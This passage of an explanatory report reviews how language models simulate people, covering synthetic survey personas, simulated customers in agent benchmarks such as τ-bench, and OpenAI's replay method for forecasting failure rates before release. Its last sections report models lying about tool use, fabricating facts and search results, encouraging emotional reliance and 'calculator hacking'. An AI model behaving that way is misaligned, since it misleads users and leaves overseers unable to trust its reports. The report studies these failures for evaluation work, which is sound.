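If two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.8, for example, 90% would mean a correlation of 0.72 between people and personas. The figure measures how well the simulation ranks products, so a simulation that rated every product one point too low could still score 100%. The personas that nearly always answered 3 scored about 80%. The figure also does not measure how well the simulation predicts purchases, because people and personas only said what they would buy and the products were hypothetical.

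In one of the study's experiments, Gemini received no demographic information, and its ratings had the same mean as the real ones. They also matched the real distribution more closely (0.91) than when the personas included demographics, but ρ fell from 92% to 50%. A company that checked only the mean and the distribution would have chosen the version that was much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

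The researchers had also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the statements would work on other surveys. With new statements for a different question, about the product's relevance, ρ was 82%. However, the method outperformed a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys, by 88% to 65%.

Adding detail to simulated personas can make their average prediction less accurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines personas written by language models. According to a review by the consultancy Kromatic, *Can Synthetic Personas Replace Customer Discovery?*, short census-style personas predicted the 2024 US presidential election reasonably well, while richly detailed ones predicted a Democratic victory in every state. Each invented hobby or opinion may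 be plausible for its persona, but if most of them are slightly skewed in the same political direction, the simulated electorate's overall vote will be skewed too.

### Too little variation

In *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published by the user research firm Nielsen Norman Group in October 2026, simulated respondents gave the same main answer as people but missed most of the variety in people's answers. Rachel Banawa asked 120 simulated professionals on a commercial platform a question that 604 technology and design professionals had already answered: which field best describes the work of studying people's needs and turning the findings into product recommendations? About 70% of the people and 84% of the simulated respondents used terms related to "UX" (user experience). A company that wanted to know whether another name had replaced UX would therefore have reached the same conclusion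 from either set of answers.

However, the simulated respondents used about a dozen labels, while the people used more than 50, according to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the study. Some of this difference comes from sample size, since 604 people would mention more rare labels than 120. The platform also reworded the question in some interviews, which may have affected the answers.

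Basing personas on real people doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, personas built from real customers' histories still had less diverse preferences than the real people they were compared with, about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. A persona's opinions are also easier to predict from one another than a real person's. Barrie and Cerina (2026) found this in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, which compared 28 models with a 2024 survey of Americans on 52 attitudes. Simulations are therefore likely to include too few people who combine opinions in unusual ways, such as devout churchgoers who want marijuana legalised.

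Hu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers train language models. A model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which rewards it for giving some probability to everything people write. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which favours a single best answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this second stage. On questions where people mostly agree, the second stage improved scores by up to 40 points. The improvement shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions predictions became worse.

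On questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted answers less accurately than an even split across the options would have. Designers of fraud warnings and content filters especially need to predict how people with these traits and beliefs will behave. Adding more personas doesn't help if none of them would ever do what a few real people do.

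### Distorted differences between groups

Companies often want to know which group of customers feels most strongly about something. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict this, using ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, they gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic details of each of about 100 real respondents.

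The models predicted the overall distribution of answers well, especially when the prompt asked for probabilities. They were less useful for predicting individuals' answers. A lookup table of the most common answer in each demographic group was right 59% of the time on the American questions, and no model beat it. On the international questions, the models were mostly 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

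The models also greatly overstated how much demographics affect answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with η², the share of variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the real figure was about 10% and the simulated one 60% to 69%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between groups was more than twice its real size, and the model gave the most extreme view to the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Larger models did not reliably do better.

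The typical gap and the error rates probably overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from the full surveys, but the simulated gaps from only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. Even if exactly 18% of every category had great confidence in banks, samples of 14 would typically show a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest categories. A perfect simulation would therefore also seem to exaggerate the gaps, and would often pick the wrong group. But chance can't explain the most extreme results, because in a sample of this size it would make political views appear to explain about 6% of the variation, far less than 67%.

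Other simulations make groups too similar. Pipeline Mag reports that in the Nielsen Norman Group comparison, 93% of simulated product managers used UX terms, but only 44% of real ones did. This suggests that models may exaggerate differences linked to identity and flatten those linked to jobs. If so, no single correction would work for both. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared personas with a national survey of media use. With Gemini, errors differed between groups by up to nearly 50 percentage points, or about 40 without the teenagers, whose ages did not match. Correcting the overall average would leave most of that difference.

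Comparisons between designs have a related weakness. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, show that changing what a simulated person sees can also change the traits the model assumes that person has. If a persona's income is unspecified, for example, a model might answer as a richer customer when shown a $900 phone than when shown a $200 one. The two simulated groups then differ in wealth as well as in the phone they saw, so the design's effect may look larger or smaller than it is. A live A/B test avoids this by assigning real people to the two versions at random.

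### Stated intentions and actions

People don't always do what they say, and even a perfect simulation of a survey would share this main weakness of surveys. The models that scored best on SimBench did better on opinion surveys than on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas, although these choices were hypothetical too.

Li and colleagues' security benchmark, SP-ABCBench, comes closer to testing the behaviour that matters for safety. Its 30 tests are based on 15 earlier studies of real people. Four tests concern attitudes to security and privacy, 11 concern behaviour, and 15 examine whether related attitudes and traits go together as they do in people. The 12 models tested had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100. With the shortest personas, models averaged 65.9 on the attitude tests and 56.1 on the behaviour tests.

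In one of the original experiments, people disclosed more sensitive information on a web page that looked like a casual quiz than on one that looked like a professional survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this result with the shortest personas but reversed it with the most detailed ones, whose simulated participants trusted the professional page and treated the quiz as a threat. A privacy team that relied on the detailed personas would have wrongly concluded that people were more likely to disclose sensitive information on the professional page.

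The behaviour scores need careful reading. They depend on r, the simulated rate of a behaviour under one condition divided by its rate under the other. A ratio of 1, which means that the condition had no effect, scores 50. For ratios from 1 to 100 the formula is

score = 50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100).

The score does not take into account the size of the effect in real people. If a behaviour was 1.4 times as common among real people under one condition as under another, a simulation that reproduced this exactly would score 54. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires a ratio of more than 60 and could well exaggerate the real effect. The median behaviour score of 51.5 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so the typical simulation showed a small effect in the right direction.

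People's attitude to risk also affects what they do, for example when a worker decides whether to skip a safety check to save time. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, so someone who maximises the average payoff prefers it to a certain $65, though many people would take the certain money. The choices of the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a payoff maximiser, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42.

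Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and people probably depart from payoff maximisation more on these than on most gambles. They also asked the models to choose for themselves rather than predict what a person would choose. The result is therefore a warning about simulations that put a model in a user's place and assume it will take risks as a person would. Giving the model a persona might reduce the mismatch, but the researchers did not test that.

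Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models to answer as study participants. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and Patient B's drinking, drug use or smoking may have contributed to the illness. People and models gave nearly the same average rating of such a patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people chose to give the kidney to Patient A, compared with only 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from other models. In most of their other answers, the models left the decision to chance.

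The models' answer is a poor prediction of what people choose, even though some readers will think it is fairer. A hospital that tested a simulation only on the question about responsibility would have seen an almost perfect match and had no reason to expect the later error. The human answers came from a hypothetical scenario, so people may choose differently with a real kidney.

### Substitute stakeholders in requirements work

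These studies mostly give the model a set of answers to choose from. Engineers who write requirements also need stakeholders to raise problems that nobody has listed. *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering* (Resendez, Hornback and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could raise such problems for a system that shares health and genetic data securely across Europe. A project had spent 18 months assembling 366 requirements from the literature and from surveys, workshops and focus groups with about 60 experts.

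GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote requirements for the same system, either with no assigned role or in the role of a paediatrician or a geneticist. The researchers based the two roles on the biographies and publications of real specialists. They gave the models no background material, a summary of the project proposal, or scientific literature. They ran each combination 50 times, which produced 1,350 lists of requirements.

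Resendez and colleagues counted a generated requirement as a match if its meaning was close enough, on a numerical measure of similarity, to that of at least one expert requirement. On average, only 0.58% to 5.33% of the generated requirements matched, depending on the combination of model, role and background material. The highest rate came from Gemini in the role of a geneticist without background material. Gemini wrote about 22 requirements per list without such material, so roughly one per list matched.

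Telling a model to act as a paediatrician or a geneticist made little difference, and giving it background material shortened its lists but did not bring them closer to the experts'. Repeated lists were also nearly identical in meaning, so asking for a geneticist's view 50 times gave the team roughly one opinion rather than the range that 50 geneticists would offer.

Some of the 95% of generated requirements counted as unmatched may still be useful. The measure can miss a match when two requirements differ in wording or detail, and the experts may have overlooked real needs. It also doesn't show how many of the 366 expert requirements the models missed. Resendez and colleagues suggest using the lists to start workshop discussions, which seems sensible as long as the experts still attend.

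### Early screening

Simulated people may still be good enough for choosing which ideas to test on real people. Maier and colleagues propose that companies use them to screen product ideas and keep human panels for the most promising. Their ranking results support this for personal care products, which people discuss at length online, but the researchers warn that the method may fail for products that rarely appear in the model's training text.

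*Your Synthetic Users primer* reports a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 social science experiments with 105,165 participants. A language model predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90% of the time, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, but it predicted effects nearly twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect doesn't change their ranking, but it can mislead a team deciding whether a warning prevents enough accidents to be worth adding. MeasuringU's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* also concludes that simulated surveys match real ones on averages but not on details.

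Whether predictions are improving depends on the task. SimBench scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, which is a good reason to expect newer models to predict survey answers better. But on the security benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 50 while its smaller version scored 61. In the kidney study, the reasoning models matched people's choices less closely than the other models did. More knowledge probably helps a model predict common opinions, but it may help less when people act on habit or on a view of fairness that the model's training discourages.

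Some screening mistakes also stay hidden, because a company that tests only the ideas simulated people liked never learns which rejected ideas real people would have preferred. It could test a few of the rejected ideas, or use a small human sample to correct the simulated answers statistically, although in the Korean study such a correction helped only in a narrow sense. Wrongly rejecting a new toothpaste loses the company some sales, but if it rejects a safeguard because no simulated user seemed to need it, it may not discover the mistake until a real user is hurt.

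## Testing products with simulated users

A company with a working product can have simulated people use it instead of asking them about it. One language model plays a user with a given goal, the product responds, and the two continue until the simulated user ends the conversation. A program or a second language model then scores the result. Developers often test customer-service chatbots this way, because the user's side of the conversation is only text.

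### A return at an online shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It tests an AI agent, a language model that can look up and change records with software tools. The agent serves customers of an invented shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks) and must follow a written policy.

In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. GPT-4's instruction says that in this case she prefers whichever saves her more money, but wants to hear both amounts. It also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent can't see the instruction, so it has to learn what she wants by talking to her.

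When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state. In that state, the agent has requested a return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card, and has changed nothing else. The program also searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts she asked about. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. This scoring is quick and objective, but it misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after returning an item without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

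The scoring also requires every task to have exactly one correct ending, so the researchers rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one outcome. If an instruction didn't state a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. Real customers often contact a shop before they have decided details like this.

Simulation has one clear advantage over human testers here, because a language model can bring the same problem to the agent any number of times without remembering the last attempt. Yao and colleagues use this to measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated probability that it would succeed in all of k runs is

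C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a success rate of 75%, but the estimated probability of two successes out of two is only 15/28, or about 54%.

Later versions give the simulated user more to do. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the simulated user of a telecom service can operate the system as well as talk about it. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which varies the simulated user's behaviour and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

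Developers also have to choose which language model will play the user. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five internal experts rated the realism of six candidates in ten scenarios, and the developers chose Claude Sonnet 5. Such ratings can rule out a clumsy simulator, but a simulator can sound human without behaving as people do. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, found that judges recognised simulated patients' replies less often than they would have by guessing. But the simulated patients were more formal than the human ones and varied less in emotion. To find out whether a simulator produces the right test result, developers have to run the same test with people.

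### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had both people and language models play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 Americans and divided them into three groups, each of which covered every task. The participants read the customer's instruction and typed their own messages to an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

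The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A company that required 75% before release could therefore have approved the agent even though it fell more than 11 percentage points short with people.

Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: how customers write, how they give information, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite expression. If M is the rate among simulated customers and H the rate among people, the score for a feature is

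100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth comparison uses the calibration error. The researchers sort the tasks into bands of difficulty, find the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each band, and average the gaps without regard to their direction. The sixth compares the ratings that people and language models gave the agent after a conversation. With the calibration error (ECE) and the average rating error (MAE) both expressed as fractions, the index is

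[D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)] / 6,

where D1 to D4 are the four behaviour scores.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three human groups scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, which is a realistic upper limit because people also differ. The table shows these scores and those of two other models.

| Who played the customer | Writing style | Giving information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Index |
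|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

The index is a poor guide to which simulator a company should use for a release decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom because it wrote so unlike a customer, but its calibration error was as low as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a customer but predicted success much less accurately. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately. A company that wants to know how often its agent will succeed should look first at the calibration error.

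More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Scores clearly rose with general ability only among OpenAI's models. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, probably because the models had trouble following the complicated instructions.

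Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The human success rate of 63.6% is an imperfect standard because the participants were playing somebody else. They can fail a task by misreading the instruction sheet, which would not happen to a customer with a real order. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to filter out careless conversations, which probably reduced this problem, but some of the 14-point gap may still come from role-playing.

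The participants also often disagreed with the scoring program's results. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Neither rating is enough by itself, because customers can't see the database and may overlook a wrong refund, while the program can't measure whether the agent was helpful.

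### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to simulated customers disclosing information early, staying polite and rarely pushing back. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. When asked for a name, postcode and order number, the participant typed only a name and postcode, tried a user ID when that failed, and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message.

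People also reveal their wishes gradually in other settings. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. In all but the gift conversations, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people more often worked step by step. The people talked to a wider range of assistants than the simulated users did, which may explain part of the difference.

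Testing an agent only with simulated customers who volunteer information doesn't show whether it can ask the right questions. The car assistant described earlier did worse with drivers who waited to be asked.

Little pushback hides other faults. In an airline task, a person who was looking at the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice and gave no further explanation. GPT-4o, in a similar muddle, apologised, asked for help finding the trip and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to another booking. An agent can recover easily from a mistake if the customer explains the problem and suggests what to do next. (The person had supplied the wrong booking number, so the example shows impatience better than it shows a reaction to the agent's error.)

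The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a persona prompt based on their own findings, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. The share of words that came in the first two messages also moved towards the human figure.

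However, the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and emotional language became rarer even though the prompt called for frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was a small experiment with one model, and a better prompt might succeed. But a team that checked only politeness would have thought the simulator had improved.

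### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people from several countries. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the language model that played the customer in the shop's 115 tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that updates its simulator between two tests could easily mistake such a change for an improvement in its product.

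The researchers then chose 18 of the tasks for people to try. To balance the difficulty, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks from each level of success, from zero successful runs to five, which set the average simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%.

Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The first group's average almost equals the simulated 50% because the simulation overestimated success on some tasks and underestimated it on others, and these errors cancelled out. A team that compared only averages would have missed the errors for this group.

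The simulation was also too optimistic on average for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With these speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2%. The gap in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that wording alone caused the gap. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

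The two groups' success rates were 11 percentage points apart, so any one prediction from a single simulated customer would have been wrong by at least 5.5 points for one of them.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, which they defined as those it failed in all five simulated runs. The agent succeeded on these tasks in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. The definition explains at least part of the gap, because any success with human participants would count as an underestimate. Chance also contributes, since an agent that completes a task for simulated customers 20% of the time has a 33% probability (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Similarly, when the agent succeeds in all five simulated runs, any error must be an overestimate. The result for tasks of medium difficulty is more informative.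 The agent succeeded on them in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of human conversations.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with real ones. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. Engineers who read only the simulated failures would probably work on the agent's accuracy, although real customers may need more help explaining what they want.

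Changing the prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

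The 45.2% success rate for all American participants in this study shouldn't be compared with the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues tested a newer agent on every shop and airline task. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 18 shop tasks, which they had selected to include many hard ones, and they had removed names and personality cues from the instructions. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that one group of people was harder to serve. The study by Seshadri and colleagues also can't be used to estimate how much simulation inflates success overall, because its task selection fixed the simulated average at 50%.

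### People who ask the wrong question

Unlike the customers in τ-bench, who want a transaction, many people use a language model to get an answer. Developers usually test how well a model answers by giving it complete exam questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much the results change when a person asks the model instead. They showed people 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and let them consult either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B in their own words.

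When the models were tested without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. When people used the models, the difference shrank to between 5 and 9 points. People sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, but they also left out information that the stronger model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of the conversations, the person had not given GPT-4o a near-copy of the original question.

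A simulated user did not reproduce these mistakes. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exam question and told it to get the answer from the chatbot. These simulations greatly overestimated how well people would do. The simulated users' success rates on individual questions also correlated with people's at only 0.41 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.39 when it was Llama-3.1-8B. The chatbots' accuracy without any user predicted people's results better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.61.

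Chang and colleagues then trained the simulator on real people's conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlations rose considerably, to 0.63 and 0.65, although the predicted success rate for a question was still wrong by 15 to 17 points on average. These results are better than those Zhou and colleagues got from their four specialised models, perhaps because Chang and colleagues trained their simulator on people doing the same task.

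People may also read an answer and fail to benefit from it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether the symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again.

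ChatGPT's advice left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%, still below the app's own score of 19 correct out of 27, or about 70%. The participants read a prepared results page and did not chat, so the trial did not test how well they would have described their own symptoms. The trial included no simulated patients, but one that simply followed the advice would not have reproduced the step the trial measured, in which a person weighs the advice against a first impression.

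### Ranking assistants

Simulated users have done better at ranking products. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for help with mathematics problems or writing a document. The participants rated the assistants from 1 to 10. One copy of GPT-4o then played the users, and a second copy rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

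With a basic prompt that told it to reason before each message, the simulated mathematics student wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes wordy and overly cooperative messages as a common result of simple prompts. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of each real user, covering traits such as message length, how often the user asked for clarification, and what the user already knew or wanted.

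The profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A rank correlation of 1 means that both rank the assistants in the same order. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones. Part of the remaining disagreement probably comes from using GPT-4o as the rater, because its ratings of the real conversations did not match people's perfectly either (0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents).

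This is good evidence that simulated users can help a company narrow down a list of candidates. However, the correlations are between averages for 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of difficulty or type of document, so they don't show that a simulator can predict how one person's conversation will go. Even people who used the same assistant for the same mathematics problem gave it different ratings in 85% of pairs.

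The profiles also came from the conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce. GPT-4o read what a real user had written, listed the user's habits and knowledge, and then played that user. A company could build such profiles from the logs of an existing product, but before a first release it would have to guess them. The persona prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried was closer to such a guess because it described customers in general. It made the match worse.

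An error that affects every agent equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but simulated customers may help some agents more than others. If a simulated customer volunteers every detail, an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains no advantage, and the test could favour a faster agent that real customers would find less useful. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

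## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

A company can test the next version of its product on what users wrote to the current one. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which takes conversations between people and a released language model, removes the model's last reply and has a newer model answer instead. The method is used to forecast how often the newer model will misbehave after release.

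Replay uses messages that real users wrote, including the short, muddled and impatient ones, so no language model has to play the user. But replay still involves a model of human behaviour, namely the assumption that people will keep writing what they wrote to the old model. That assumption would fail if, for example, the new model were so much better at tax questions that many more people started asking them.

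### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked what the hotels would cost in total. A program first removes identifying details from the conversation. The researchers then pick one of the user's messages at random, such as the question about hotels, and delete everything after it. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, and the replay ends. A longer replay would become unrealistic, as replayed road traffic does, because the user's next message responds to what GPT-5.2 wrote, not to GPT-5.4's reply.

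A program searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades every reply for each failure on the list. Of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

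Write r(5.4→5.2) for the share of replies with a given failure when GPT-5.4 answers messages that people wrote to GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for the share among GPT-5.4's real replies after release. The forecast is

r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4→5.2).

If a grader finds harassment in 20 of 200,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates. A failure the grader can't recognise will be missing from both rates, so a forecast can look accurate even when both are too low.

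### Forecasts for four releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release. They then improved the test software and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

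OpenAI already had a test for harmful content, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. Williams and colleagues compared replay with this test on 13 cases in which the real rate of a failure had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Replay predicted a fall, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts.

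Replay's advantage is smaller than it appears from the percentages. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7. With smaller changes included, replay scores 20 out of 27 and the difficult prompts score 16.

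Replay also forecasts the failure rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve because some failures are always far more common than others. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.87.

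### The forecast of no change

Replay did not beat this simple forecast of no change overall. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate (forecast of no change) | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
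| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If p is the forecast rate and q the real one, the loss is

L = −[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)],

and a lower loss is better. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better).

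This measure gives common failures a lot of weight. Replay's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which counted against it more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking, a much rarer failure. Replay would have had the lower average loss if the fabricated facts category were excluded, but its average loss would have exceeded the other method's by much more if the excluded category were lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise. Twenty categories are too few to settle which method is better on average.

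Replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers' explanation is that many of GPT-5.4's failure rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat, while the test software added errors of its own even where nothing had changed.

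The result for the 11 categories is partly guaranteed, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. A company also cannot know before release which categories these will be. But replay can reveal problems in a new model in advance, as it did with the rise in lying about tools, and a forecast of no change never can. Replay is therefore useful for a release decision even if its average score is no better, provided that the company treats a predicted rise as a reason to investigate.

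### The miss on calculator hacking

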